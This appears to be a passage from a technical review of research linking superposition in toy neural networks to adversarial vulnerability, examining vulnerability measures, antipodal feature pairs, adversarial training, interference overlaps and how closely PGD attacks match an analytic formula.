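Neither article gives a formula for the quantity in the ratio, and the choice affects what the ratio measures. With 100 features in 20 dimensions and dense inputs, the network cannot reconstruct most of the variation. Its squared error is about 6.7 before any attack, and the attack adds about 0.33. A ratio of total errors under attack would therefore mostly compare how well the networks reconstruct clean inputs. A ratio of added errors would measure the attack, but it would also reflect the size of the attack budget, which differs between networks. Added error divided by the squared budget would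 come closest to the gain formulas.

### The two sweeps

Using the analytic attack, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability rose sharply as superposition formed, to more than three times that of the network without superposition. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. This was the first experimental evidence for the link between superposition and adversarial examples.

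Their study of how networks arrange equally important features helps to compare the two sweeps. It used 400 features and 30 dimensions, but they report that neither number much affects how many features are stored per dimension, as long as features far outnumber dimensions. Doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features stored. At the same sparsity, networks of different sizes should therefore store similar numbers of features per dimension, until there are no more features to add.

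Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, lowering the feature density exponentially from 1.0 to 0.1. In an appendix, they repeated the original experiment with the analytic attack. When features per dimension are plotted against 1/(1 − S), which runs from 1 to 10, the trend changes where 1/(1 − S) is about 1.7 and again where it is about 4. They attribute the first change to the onset of superposition and the second to arrangements that go beyond antipodal pairs.

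The value of 1.7 agrees with the calculation for two features in one dimension, where the antipodal pair becomes the better solution once the density 1 − S falls below 4/7, or equivalently once 1/(1 − S) exceeds 1.75. The same comparison applies to each dimension of the larger network as long as there are features left to store. Above 1.75, most dimensions should therefore hold two features, and as sparsity rises further, the number of features per dimension stays near 2 for a while. Elhage and colleagues had already found that networks tend to stay at this value.

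Elimadi's results for networks of the same size provide a check on both ends of the range. At a sparsity of 0.7 or less, the networks dropped most of their features, with or without adversarial examples in training. Antipodal pairs in 20 dimensions would store 40 features and drop 60. At 0.98 or more, the networks represented all 100, or five per dimension. Gorton and Lewis's series ends at 0.9, so it leaves out the sparsest conditions, including those where gradient masking is worst. At S = 0.9, only about one input in 38,000 has no active features.

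Their printed formula for features per dimension has the wrong denominator, which appears to be only a slip. The formula divides by all 100 features, so with columns of length 1 it could never give more than 1, yet they treat values above 1 as evidence of superposition.

Using the analytic attack, which they consider less suitable for measuring squared error, Gorton and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability across the trained networks. With the noisy gradient step, which they used for their main results, vulnerability again rose with both sparsity and features per dimension, but less regularly, and it dropped noticeably where the features form antipodal pairs. Shi and colleagues cite the 0.99 figure in their survey without mentioning this drop.

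### How far the curves match the predicted gains

For evenly spread columns of length 1, the gain formulas allow vulnerability to grow with F, the number of features per dimension, in three ways, depending on the measure of vulnerability. The figures for the whole output assume that every ReLU is active.

| Features per dimension (F) | One readout: √F | One readout squared, or whole output: F | Whole output squared: F² |
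|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 5 | 25 |

All three rules predict that vulnerability rises when superposition sets in, as it does in the experiments, but they differ in how much. For vulnerability to triple, a network needs nine features per dimension under the first rule (the square-root rule), three under the second and 1.73 under the third. A network with 100 features and 20 dimensions can store at most five features per dimension, so its vulnerability could not triple under the square-root rule. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the maximum is 13.3 per dimension, and vulnerability could rise by a factor of up to 3.65 under the same rule.

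The middle column best fits the description of the two curves as closely parallel. That would make sense for squared errors on very sparse data, where few ReLUs are open and most of the error is in one or two outputs. With more open ReLUs, the squared gain should be between F and F². For ten open ReLUs chosen at random from a network with five features per dimension, it would be about 12.

The correlation of 0.99 does not show which rule is right. If F takes values spread evenly between 1 and 5, its correlation is 0.995 with its square root and 0.986 with its square, so all three rules would produce a correlation of about 0.99, even though their predictions at five features per dimension range from 2.24 to 25. Distinguishing them would require plotting vulnerability against F on logarithmic scales and measuring the slope, which would be 1/2, 1 or 2.

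The spacing of the networks makes the coefficient even less informative, because a few clusters in the right order are enough for a high correlation. If the densities are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, about seven of the 30 networks lie before the onset of superposition, where F is close to 1, and another eleven lie between the two transitions, where F approaches 2 and stays there. Only the other twelve cover the range above.

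Column length is another problem, because longer columns raise the gain and the measured features per dimension by the same factor. Elhage and colleagues explain that networks with positive interference learn a negative bias to remove it, then lengthen their columns to compensate for the bias. In the trained pentagon, this raises both the gain and the measured features per dimension by a factor of 1.37, although the number of stored features and the angles between them stay the same.

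Antipodal pairs have only negative interference and do not need this adjustment, so columns probably grow longer mainly after the second transition, where features per dimension also rise above 2. Some of the agreement between the curves there may come from longer columns rather than additional features. Shi and colleagues therefore call the measure a norm-based proxy. Counting the columns above a minimum length, as Elimadi does, would separate the two effects.

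The experiments confirm that vulnerability rises with superposition, starting at about the predicted sparsity, but they do not confirm a particular formula for the size of the increase.

### What else changes with sparsity

Gorton and Lewis call sparsity their instrumental variable. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only through the quantity under study, here the amount of superposition. Sparsity doesn't meet this condition, because the experimenters also draw the test inputs from the sparser distribution and set the budget from the average length of those inputs. With 100 features, the average length is roughly √(100(1 − S)/3), and the budget is a tenth of that:

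| 1/(1 − S) | Active features per input | Average input norm | Budget | Squared budget, relative to S = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.8 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 59 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The attacks therefore differ across the networks in the series. On dense data, the attacker could use the whole budget to move one feature by 0.58, more than half its range. At S = 0.9, the attacker could move one feature by at most 0.18. Fewer ReLUs are also open, because each input contains fewer features.

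Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that changing the data complicates the comparison, but argue that the change should work against the trend they observed. When fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are open, so less of a perturbation gets through and the network should be more robust. If so, the experiment underestimates the effect of superposition.

Suppose a network has fixed weights that give each of its 20 dimensions to a single feature and ignore the other 80 features. An attack with budget ε can increase this network's squared error by ε² whether the input is dense or sparse, because changes to a stored feature pass straight through. The added error divided by the squared budget therefore stays the same across the series, while the added error itself falls to a tenth because the squared budget does. Sparser data alone would not make this network look more vulnerable by either measure.

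In a network with superposition, closing ReLUs reduces the largest possible change in the output. With 100 evenly spread features in 20 dimensions, the gain falls from 5 to about 3.5 when only ten ReLUs are open, if their directions are roughly random. Gradient masking shifts the measured values in the same direction, because an attack that misses some weaknesses on sparse inputs makes sparser networks look safer than they are. The phrase "more robust" in the authors' reply covers both effects, but a closed ReLU protects the output only if the attacker cannot open it. If it only blocks the gradient, an attacker can still exploit the weakness with another method.

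The shrinking budget also limits how the published ratios can be interpreted. If vulnerability were simply the added squared error, then at S = 0.9 even a network with five features per dimension and all its ReLUs open would reach only 25/10 = 2.5 times the baseline. If a single readout accounted for the damage, the ratio would be 5/10, and the network would appear less vulnerable than one without superposition. Existing errors can add to the damage, as in the pentagon, where output 1 was already too low before the attack. Still, the gain alone could not easily produce a clear rise in raw added error, so the plotted vulnerability probably takes the budget or the clean error into account in some way.

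Dividing by the clean error would introduce another dependence on sparsity. For the network with 20 dedicated features, the clean error falls from 6.7 on dense data to 2.5 at S = 0.9. Storing 40 features in antipodal pairs would reduce it to 1.9. A smaller denominator raises the ratio even if the attack does no more harm. For these two arrangements, the clean error falls by less than the squared budget does, so the ratio would still understate the trend. The authors' reply therefore holds under the most likely definitions of vulnerability, but they argued only for the direction of the bias and did not measure its size.

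The range between the two transitions partly tests whether vulnerability depends directly on sparsity or on features per dimension. Over this range, the density falls from about 0.59 to 0.25 and the squared budget shrinks by more than half, but the arrangement changes much less once the antipodal pairs have formed. Vulnerability should therefore keep changing steadily if it depends directly on sparsity, and level off if it depends on features per dimension. For the analytic attack, the parallel curves that Elhage and colleagues describe support features per dimension. The dip found with the gradient step fits neither explanation.

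A more direct test would remove the differences in the data by attacking all 30 networks on the same inputs with the same absolute budget. Those inputs would have to be sparse, because networks trained on sparse inputs would reconstruct dense ones badly even before an attack. Another option is to keep the sparsity of the training data fixed and change the amount of superposition by other means. Gorton and Lewis point to their adversarially trained networks, which store fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity and are also less vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes in a classifier of fixed width and found that its accuracy on attacked inputs fell as the number of classes per dimension rose.

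## Why the arrangement of features matters as well as their number

In Gorton and Lewis's tied autoencoders, features per dimension did not fully determine how vulnerable a network was to attack. Vulnerability to the gradient attack dipped at antipodal pairs, even though features per dimension had already risen. Networks trained to resist attacks were also often more robust than their features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are easier to attack than others, but they don't establish the cause of either result.

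### An antipodal pair under attack

An antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1 and no bias has the outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The row for feature 1 is (1, −1), so only feature 2 interferes with it, with equal strength and opposite sign. An attacker moves the readouts most by raising one feature and lowering the other equally, which changes each readout by 1.41 per unit of L2 budget.

The two readouts always have opposite signs, so the ReLU blocks one of them. If both outputs could respond, an attack with budget ε would add 4ε² to the squared error of a perfectly reconstructed input. Blocking one output halves this to 2ε², which is still twice the ε² added in a network without superposition, where each stored feature has its own dimension. The pairs can therefore explain a dip in vulnerability only if the arrangements that came before them were even more vulnerable.

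Elhage and colleagues found that three features sometimes share two dimensions, with directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle and overlaps of −1/2. When two of the three are present at similar strength, neither output is blocked. Raising one feature and lowering the other then changes each output by 1.06 per unit of budget, adding 2.25ε² to the squared error. The pair is 11 per cent less vulnerable than this, even though it stores 2 features per dimension and the triangle stores 1.5. When only one feature is present, the triangle is less vulnerable than the pair, because its added error falls to 1.5ε². Blocking may cause the dip, but on these figures it would produce only a small one.

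A second candidate is that a single gradient step overshoots. Suppose both features of a pair are present, at 0.6 and 0.5. Output 1 is 0.1, output 2 is zero, and both are 0.5 too low. The gradient lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2, which at first increases the error. Once the difference between the features changes sign, however, output 2 opens and moves towards its correct value:

| Step length | x₁ − x₂ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Squared error |
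|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.29 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

A step of 0.29, the full budget at a feature density of 0.25, can leave the network more accurate than it was before the attack. Such cases matter because the gradient depends on existing errors, and pairs with only one feature present have almost none. The attack therefore uses nearly all its budget on pairs with both features present. At this density, a network of 20 pairs has an average of 1.25 such pairs per input. When an input has exactly one, the full step adds about 0.15 to the squared error, averaged over all values of the two features, whereas stopping at the most damaging point would add about 0.24.

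Gorton and Lewis describe no dip for the analytic attack, which is consistent with both candidate explanations. That attack can pick a pair where the full step does not overshoot. It also cannot mix rows, so it adds only 1.88ε² in the triangle, less than the 2ε² it adds in the pair.

Repeating the sweep with a PGD attack that keeps the most damaging point on its path would test whether an overshooting step causes the dip. If the dip disappeared, overshooting would be the likely cause. If it remained, the next step would be to measure how much the same perturbations change the readouts before the ReLU. A dip caused by blocked outputs should vanish there.

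### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training uses attacked inputs as well as clean ones. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks this way over the same range of feature densities, weighting the errors on clean and attacked inputs equally. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, but that does not fully explain their robustness, because many were more robust than ordinary networks that stored the same number per dimension.

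By the measure Bereska and colleagues use, adversarial training can increase the number of features a network effectively uses while making it more robust. They estimate this number with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split hidden-layer activity into many rarely active features.

In the toy model, column length could account for part of the gap. Shortening every column by 10 per cent lowers features per dimension by 19 per cent but reduces the squared change in the output by 34 per cent. The network would therefore look unexpectedly robust even if the angles between its features stayed the same.

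The choice of attack is another possible cause. Gorton and Lewis used a one-step gradient attack for training and testing. As the antipodal pair shows, weights can make this step ineffective while a shorter step in the same direction still does harm. Testing the trained networks with PGD and the analytic attack would show how much of the extra robustness holds against those attacks.

Adversarial training may change the signs of the overlaps between features, which is the explanation closest to Gorton and Lewis's conjecture. Suppose feature 1 is present at 0.6, feature 2 is absent, and there is no bias. If their overlap is 0.5, readout 2 rises to 0.3 and feature 2 falsely appears in the output. If the overlap is −0.5, readout 2 falls to −0.3, and an attacker has to raise it by 0.3 before feature 2 starts to appear. The number of features per dimension is the same in both cases.

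Elimadi offers some evidence that adversarial training changes how features are arranged. Elimadi scaled the feature directions to unit length and, for each feature, added up its overlaps with all the others. In adversarially trained networks, the totals were near −1 for the features the network kept and higher for those it dropped. Elimadi interprets −1 as a sign of an antipodal pair and leaves open why adversarial training would favour opposite directions.

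However, the overlaps can total −1 even when the directions don't form pairs. In the triangle, the two overlaps of −1/2 add up to −1, as do the four overlaps in a regular pentagon (two of 0.309 and two of −0.809). The same holds for any group of unit directions that sum to zero. Elimadi's result therefore suggests that the surviving directions cancel out, but only the individual overlaps would show whether they form pairs.

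### Interference graphs

Gorton and Lewis drew each network as a graph to see which overlaps an attack uses. Each feature is a node, and the square of the dot product between two features sets the thickness of the line joining them. They then highlighted the part of the graph that affects a given input.

In an ordinary network, a clean input activates a few features that interfere little with each other, while an attacked input activates many overlapping features. This is the pattern to expect if the attack combines many small side effects. In an adversarially trained network, clean and attacked inputs both activate only a few features. The comparison illustrates the mechanism in one network of each kind, but it does not measure how much of the damage passes through the highlighted lines.

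Gorton and Lewis also compared the two networks' interference matrices and found that the mean off-diagonal interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network. They take this as a sign of denser superposition. It does not by itself show that the features are arranged differently, because a difference in the number of stored features could also produce it. If the stored features have unit length and spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared off-diagonal entries add up to n(n/20 − 1) for n stored features, which is 400 for 100 features and about 200 for 74. Dropping 26 features is therefore enough to halve the mean square. For random directions, the mean absolute overlap, taken over the whole matrix, halves at about 71 features. A fairer test of arrangement would compare an ordinary and an adversarially trained network that store the same number of features.

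Gorton and Lewis drew graphs for networks trained at the same sparsity with and without adversarial training. The graphs looked very similar, except that the adversarially trained networks had less superposition. This similarity doesn't rule out arrangement as the reason for their extra robustness, because the graphs use squared overlaps, which have lost their sign. Two features that suppress each other therefore get the same line as two that reinforce each other. A graph with signed lines could reveal a difference in arrangement.

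### How the worst overlap changes with width

Averages can also hide a few large overlaps. *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, by Wilkinson and Anley of the security company NCC Group, measures the largest ones. Their work includes an attack on a small classifier of handwritten digits, which led them to ask whether wider networks would leave enough overlap to exploit.

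They define the interference angle between two features as 90 degrees minus the angle between their directions. It is zero for features at right angles, and its sine equals the overlap of the two unit-length directions. They take each feature's largest interference angle with any other feature, then average these angles over all features. This average counts only positive overlaps, so a network of only antipodal pairs would score zero even though each feature's opposite interferes with it at full strength.

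Wilkinson and Anley trained tied autoencoders with up to about 1,000 hidden dimensions, using equally important features at a density of 0.05. They gave the networks 20 features plus nine for every hidden dimension, which was more than the networks could store. The number of stored features grew in proportion to the width. The mean worst-case angle fell steeply and levelled off at about 8 degrees, then rose to about 12 degrees between 256 and 512 dimensions, which corresponds to an increase in overlap from 0.14 to 0.21. Wilkinson and Anley have no compelling explanation for the rise, but speculate that the best way of packing features changes at this size.

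If a network stored every available feature along a random direction, the mean worst-case angle would be about 13 degrees at 256 dimensions and 9 degrees at 512. The trained networks do better than this at 256 dimensions and worse at 512.

Incomplete training of the wider networks could produce this result, and training them for longer would test that. The result could also come from a change from many slight overlaps to small, separate groups of features with strong overlaps inside them. In a regular pentagon, for instance, neighbouring features have an interference angle of 18 degrees however wide the rest of the network is. Counting the overlaps close to zero would test this second explanation. The distinction matters for security because in small groups, a few features interfere strongly with each feature, but most others cannot affect it at all.

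### Attacks that use many features and attacks that use few

Under an L2 budget, the gain on a readout depends on the squared overlaps in its row. Under an L-infinity budget, it depends on the average absolute overlap, which Stevinson and colleagues calculate from the cosines between class directions and use as their measure of interference. If an attacker can switch on only a few features, but at full strength, the gain depends on the largest overlaps.

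Two networks with 40 features in 20 dimensions show how far these properties can diverge. Both store two features per dimension, and all columns have length 1:

| | 20 antipodal pairs | 40 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute overlap | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Largest positive overlap | 0 | about 0.5 |
| Largest negative overlap | −1 | about −0.5 |
| Gain on one readout, L2 budget | 1.41 | 1.72 |
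| Gain on one readout, L-infinity budget | 2 | about 8 |
| Largest rise from switching on five other features | 0 | about 1.7 |

Under an L2 budget, the two networks differ in vulnerability by about a fifth. Under an L-infinity budget, the random network is four times as vulnerable as the network of pairs, because every input can contribute a little. In the random network, an attacker who switches on five absent features can push another feature's readout well above the value it would have if that feature were fully present. In the network of pairs, no combination of other features can raise a readout from zero unless the attacker can use negative inputs, but an attacker can easily erase a feature by switching on its opposite at equal strength. Stevinson and colleagues make the same point about arrangement, using two networks of equal rank that are vulnerable to different attacks.

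Training on typical inputs does little to limit the largest overlaps. Wilkinson and Anley explain the steady growth in stored features by assuming that overlaps behave like random numbers with a mean of zero. The interference from n features in m dimensions then typically adds up to √(n/m). If a network can tolerate a fixed amount of interference, the number of features it stores will grow in proportion to m. This estimate applies only to typical sums, not to those an attacker can produce by choosing the features.

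The smallest number of features needed to imitate another depends on how quickly the overlaps shrink after the largest. This is hard to estimate from a single worst case of 0.21, because the second largest overlap could be much smaller. Wilkinson and Anley examined the whole sequence of overlaps in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. In one autoencoder with about 65,000 features, the largest overlap averaged 0.49 and the 27th largest averaged 0.25. Any four of a typical feature's 27 strongest interferers could therefore imitate that feature if they were switched on together at full strength. Wilkinson and Anley caution that some of these overlaps may reflect related meanings rather than a shortage of space, and they did not test whether an input to the language model could activate such a combination.

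## Whether attacks follow the interference directions

An attacker who knows the weights can calculate the best perturbation directly. PGD only follows gradients of the error, so it might find a different weakness. Stevinson and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that the perturbations PGD finds in a small classifier closely match those calculated from the weights. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it first appears, because the classifier is linear and PGD would find the calculated direction in any linear classifier.

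### The argmax classifier

The classifier's input is a list of numbers divided into k blocks, one per class, with p numbers in each block. Each number is a piece of evidence for its class and has the same sparse distribution as an input to the tied autoencoder. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. For example, with k = 3 and p = 2, the blocks (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0) sum to 0.7, 0.6 and 0, so class 1 is correct.

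The network squeezes the kp inputs into m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than k, and computes one readout per class:

h = W_e x, z = W_d h.

The network predicts the class with the largest readout. The main version has no ReLU and no biases, so the readouts are linear functions of the input. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which converts the readouts into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. Stevinson and colleagues' trained networks are right more than 95 per cent of the time.

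Unlike the tied autoencoder, this network has separate weights for writing into the hidden layer and reading from it. Input i enters along column v_i of the encoder W_e, and the network reads class c along row w_c of the decoder W_d. In practice, training gives all the inputs in a block nearly the same encoder direction, and the decoder row for that class points the same way. The overlap between two classes is then the dot product of their decoder rows. The worked examples below assume one input per class, directions of length 1 and an exact match between encoder and decoder.

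An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues check the second condition by adding up the evidence again after the attack. Without this check, they would count some correct answers as successful attacks. For example, suppose the evidence is 0.50 for class 1 and 0.45 for class 2. Lowering the first by 0.04 and raising the second by 0.04 makes class 2 correct, so a network that switches to class 2 is right. Researchers who work with photographs cannot recompute the label this way, so they assume that a small perturbation never changes what the picture shows.

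### The best attack on a pair of classes

Let s be the source class, which the network names before the attack, and t the target class. The attacker wants to raise the margin z_t − z_s. A perturbation δ moves the hidden layer by W_e δ, so the margin changes by

(w_t − w_s)^T W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_e^T (w_t − w_s).

As with a single readout, the dot product is largest when δ is parallel to g, so the best perturbation with an L2 budget of ε raises the margin by ε|g|:

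δ = ε g / |g|.

This is Proposition 1 of Stevinson and colleagues. A corollary gives the change to each input. The entry of g for input i is v_i · (w_t − w_s), and for an input that belongs to class c in a trained network this is roughly

w_c · w_t − w_c · w_s,

the overlap of class c with the target minus its overlap with the source. The best attack adds evidence for classes that overlap more with the target and removes evidence for classes that overlap more with the source. It leaves a class alone if its two overlaps are equal.

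Six classes in two dimensions make a convenient example. Place their directions at the corners of a regular hexagon, numbered in order around it, and attack from class 1 to its neighbour, class 2, with a budget of 0.2:

| | Class 1 (source) | Class 2 (target) | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with target | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Overlap with source | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
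| Difference | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Change to the input | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Share of the rise in the margin | 8% | 8% | 33% | 8% | 8% | 33% |

The two largest changes are to classes 3 and 6, which are neither the source nor the target. Together they account for two thirds of the effect.

If all the class directions are at right angles, the differences are −1 for the source, 1 for the target and 0 for every other class. The best attack then moves evidence from the source to the target and does nothing else. For evenly spread directions, the share of the effect that comes from the source and target inputs is

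(1 − o) m/k,

where o is the overlap between source and target. All the networks in the main alignment experiment have three classes per dimension. For a pair at right angles, the source and target inputs would then supply one third of the effect and the unrelated classes two thirds.

Writing out the margin shows how this fools the network:

z_t − z_s = (1 − o)(x_t − x_s) + Σ (w_c · w_t − w_c · w_s) x_c, summed over all other classes c.

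The first term is the true difference in evidence, scaled by a constant. The second is interference, which does not affect which of the two classes has more evidence. An attacker who changes only the second term can therefore reverse the network's ranking of the classes without reversing the true ranking.

Proposition 1 covers one pair of classes at a time. To make the network predict class t, the attacker must raise t's readout above those of all the other classes, not just the source's. Stevinson and colleagues note that a class lying between the source and the target can hinder this. An attacker with no particular target would choose the class with the smallest value of (z_s − z_t)/|g|, the budget needed to make its readout equal to the source's.

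### Two models with the same rank

Stevinson and colleagues argue that a layer's rank, the number of dimensions through which it passes information, does not determine the attack. Other researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to low rank. To support their argument, Stevinson and colleagues construct two models, each with three classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 2 have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both models. Class 3 has direction (1, 1)/√2 in model A and (1, −1)/√2 in model B.

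For an attack from class 1 to class 2, w_2 − w_1 is (−1, 1). The entries of g are the dot products of this vector with the three class directions:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Length of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Model B | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 2 |

In model A, class 3 overlaps equally with the source and target classes, so the attack does not involve it. In model B, class 3 overlaps positively with the source and negatively with the target, so half of the rise in the margin comes from removing evidence for class 3.

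Besides having the same rank, the two models have encoders that stretch the hidden space by the same factors, √2 along one diagonal and 1 along the other. Their average absolute overlap is also the same. The three overlaps are 0, 0.71 and 0.71 in model A and 0, 0.71 and −0.71 in model B, so they differ only in the sign of one overlap.

The reverse attack in model B, from class 2 to class 1, has the same shares with opposite signs and therefore raises class 3. Start with 0.3 of evidence for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and none for class 3, and use a budget of 0.2:

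| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input before | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Readout before | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.21 |
| Perturbation | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Input after | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Readout after | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The attack succeeds because the network now outputs class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. If the attacker had used the whole budget on classes 1 and 2, the margin would have risen by only 0.28, just short of the 0.30 needed. With a slightly larger budget, the same approach would have changed both the network's answer and the correct answer.

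In model A, class 3 adds equally to readouts 1 and 2, so the network always ranks these two classes correctly relative to each other. However, on the same clean input, the readouts are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.64, and the network wrongly names class 3, whose direction lies between the other two. The attack between classes 1 and 2 does not involve a third class, but attacks between other pairs can. When an attack moves model A from class 1 to class 3, evidence for class 2 supplies 74 per cent of the effect.

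### How closely PGD matches the formula

Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks for each of three sizes and attacked them with untargeted PGD, which could push the input towards any wrong class, under an L2 budget of 0.2. For each successful attack, they computed the cosine similarity between the perturbation and the one given by Proposition 1, then averaged within each network before comparing networks. The average alignment was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions averaged 0.00 in all three cases.

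Second Look, a project that repeats published experiments, obtained higher values. Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* contains 80 image classifiers that the group trained for an independent replication of the same study. In 2026 the group also repeated the tests on the argmax classifier, using data with a sparsity of 0.98, and found an alignment of 1.00 at every size. It added a second comparison, with random directions that happened to produce a successful attack:

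| Classes k | Dimensions m | PGD, original | PGD, replication | Random directions that succeed, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The replicators think their values are higher because they let PGD run to the end, whereas the original attack stopped as soon as the network's answer changed. The gradient of the cross-entropy makes this plausible. If the source is the correct class, the gradient with respect to the input is

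Σ_c q_c W_e^T (w_c − w_s),

where q_c is the probability that the network currently gives to class c. Each term is the Proposition 1 direction for one possible target, weighted by that target's probability. Early in an attack, several rivals may have similar probabilities, and PGD moves in a mixture of their directions. Once one class has taken over, its probability approaches 1 and the gradient settles on its direction. Later steps then replace the early mixture. An attack that stops at the first change of answer keeps more of it.

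With only two classes there is no mixture, and PGD follows the predicted direction from its first step. More classes mean more possible rivals, which might be part of the reason the original alignment is lowest for 90 classes. It cannot be the whole reason, because when Stevinson and colleagues halved the attack budget, the alignment was 0.95 for 30 classes and 0.97 for 90. A smaller budget can succeed only on inputs close to a boundary, where a single rival may dominate from the start.

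Proposition 1 requires a target class, and in an untargeted attack the target is whichever class the network outputs after the attack. The high alignment shows that PGD moved the input in nearly the most efficient direction for reaching that class. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the class beforehand, although in a linear network one could do so by finding the class t with the smallest value of (z_s − z_t)/|g|.

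Random directions are also a weak baseline, because their average cosine with any fixed direction is zero and even a poor prediction would beat them. A harder test is to use the formula with the wrong target class. In the hexagon, the best perturbations from class 1 to class 2 and from class 1 to class 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.87, because both move the input away from the same source. An alignment of 0.97 is only modestly better. In a large network with evenly spread directions and small overlaps, the wrong target would typically give about 0.5. An alignment of 0.92 with 90 classes is therefore stronger evidence that PGD moves the input toward a particular boundary than 0.97 with six.

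These attacks also push inputs outside the range of the training data. At a sparsity of 0.98, nearly all the inputs are zero, and the perturbation given by the formula lowers many of them below zero. At three classes per dimension, an attacker who had to keep every input at zero or above would lose about a third of the squared length of the best perturbation for a typical pair. This would limit the alignment to about 0.8, so alignments close to 1 on such sparse data require negative inputs.

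### Why successful random directions are aligned too

In a linear network, a perturbation δ that uses the whole budget ε raises the margin by g · δ, which equals ε|g| times the cosine of the angle between g and δ. Its alignment therefore equals its efficiency, so a perturbation with an alignment of 0.5 achieves half of the greatest possible rise.

To change the network's answer from s to t, a perturbation needs a cosine of at least

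(z_s − z_t) / (ε|g|).

This number is positive whenever the network scores s higher before the attack. Every successful attack must therefore have some positive alignment with the formula, however the attacker found it. If each class has one input, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one typically has an absolute value of about 0.41 with six inputs, 0.18 with 30 and 0.11 with 90. The successful random directions in the replication average 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21, roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times as much. These directions happened to align unusually well with the formula, and they probably succeeded mostly on inputs that were already close to a boundary.

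This selection accounts for part of the alignment in any set of successful attacks. With six classes, it raises the alignment of random directions most of the way to that of PGD. With 90 classes it explains much less, since PGD reaches 0.92 or more and a successful random direction only 0.21. An adversarial perturbation can therefore work without closely following the interference directions, as long as it has a large enough component along them. The rest of its budget can go to changes that barely affect the margin. PGD uses little of its budget on such changes because it keeps adjusting the perturbation to increase the error.

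### A ReLU and attacks without gradients

Stevinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a bias and a ReLU after the decoder, as in the tied autoencoder. The alignment was again 0.96 for 30 classes and 0.92 for 90. They left out the network with six classes because some of its ReLUs died, meaning that they came to output only zero and never recovered during training. In that network, nearly every input has a single active feature, so the initial weights largely determine whether a readout starts out positive.

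The ReLU makes little difference to the theory. The target class can overtake a source with a positive readout only if its own readout is positive, so both ReLUs are open at the point where they cross. There the margin is the same linear function as before, apart from a constant, and its gradient is still W_e^T (w_t − w_s). Earlier in the attack, a closed ReLU can remove the target's readout from the gradient, but in these networks PGD evidently still reached nearly the same direction.

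The theory does not depend on how the attacker searches, so attacks that never compute a gradient should also find the predicted direction if they search well enough. Stevinson and colleagues tried two of them with a budget of 0.1:

- SPSA changes all the inputs randomly by a small amount, observes how the loss responds, and combines many such trials into an estimate of the gradient. Its alignment was 0.86 for 30 classes and 0.79 for 90.
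- Square Attack is a random search that uses only the network's scores. For 90 classes, its alignment was 0.55.

PGD reached 0.95 and 0.97 under the same budget.

SPSA is a weak test of independence from gradients because it estimates the same gradient that PGD computes. Its estimate gets noisier as the number of inputs grows, unless the number of trials grows too, and that alone could explain the fall from 0.86 to 0.79. Square Attack is further removed from gradients. Its alignment of 0.55 shows a clear tendency in the right direction, though some of that would come from counting only attacks that succeed. The alignment is too close to the 0.5 that the formula would typically give with the wrong target to show that the search moved precisely toward one boundary. Stevinson and colleagues call these results preliminary.

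The choice of norm also matters, because Proposition 1 assumes an L2 budget. Under an L-infinity budget, the best attack is the sign attack, which keeps only the signs of g's entries. If those entries are roughly normally distributed, the sign attack has a cosine of only about 0.8 with g, the direction the L2 formula predicts. A fair comparison would therefore use the sign pattern as the prediction.

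### Why any linear classifier would show this alignment

The proof of Proposition 1 requires only that the margin be a linear function of the input and that the budget be an L2 length, so it does not depend on superposition. The vector g is the gradient of the margin, which is the same everywhere because the margin is linear. PGD follows this gradient, so a PGD attack on one pair of classes must end up parallel to g. The same is true of any linear classifier, including one with more dimensions than classes.

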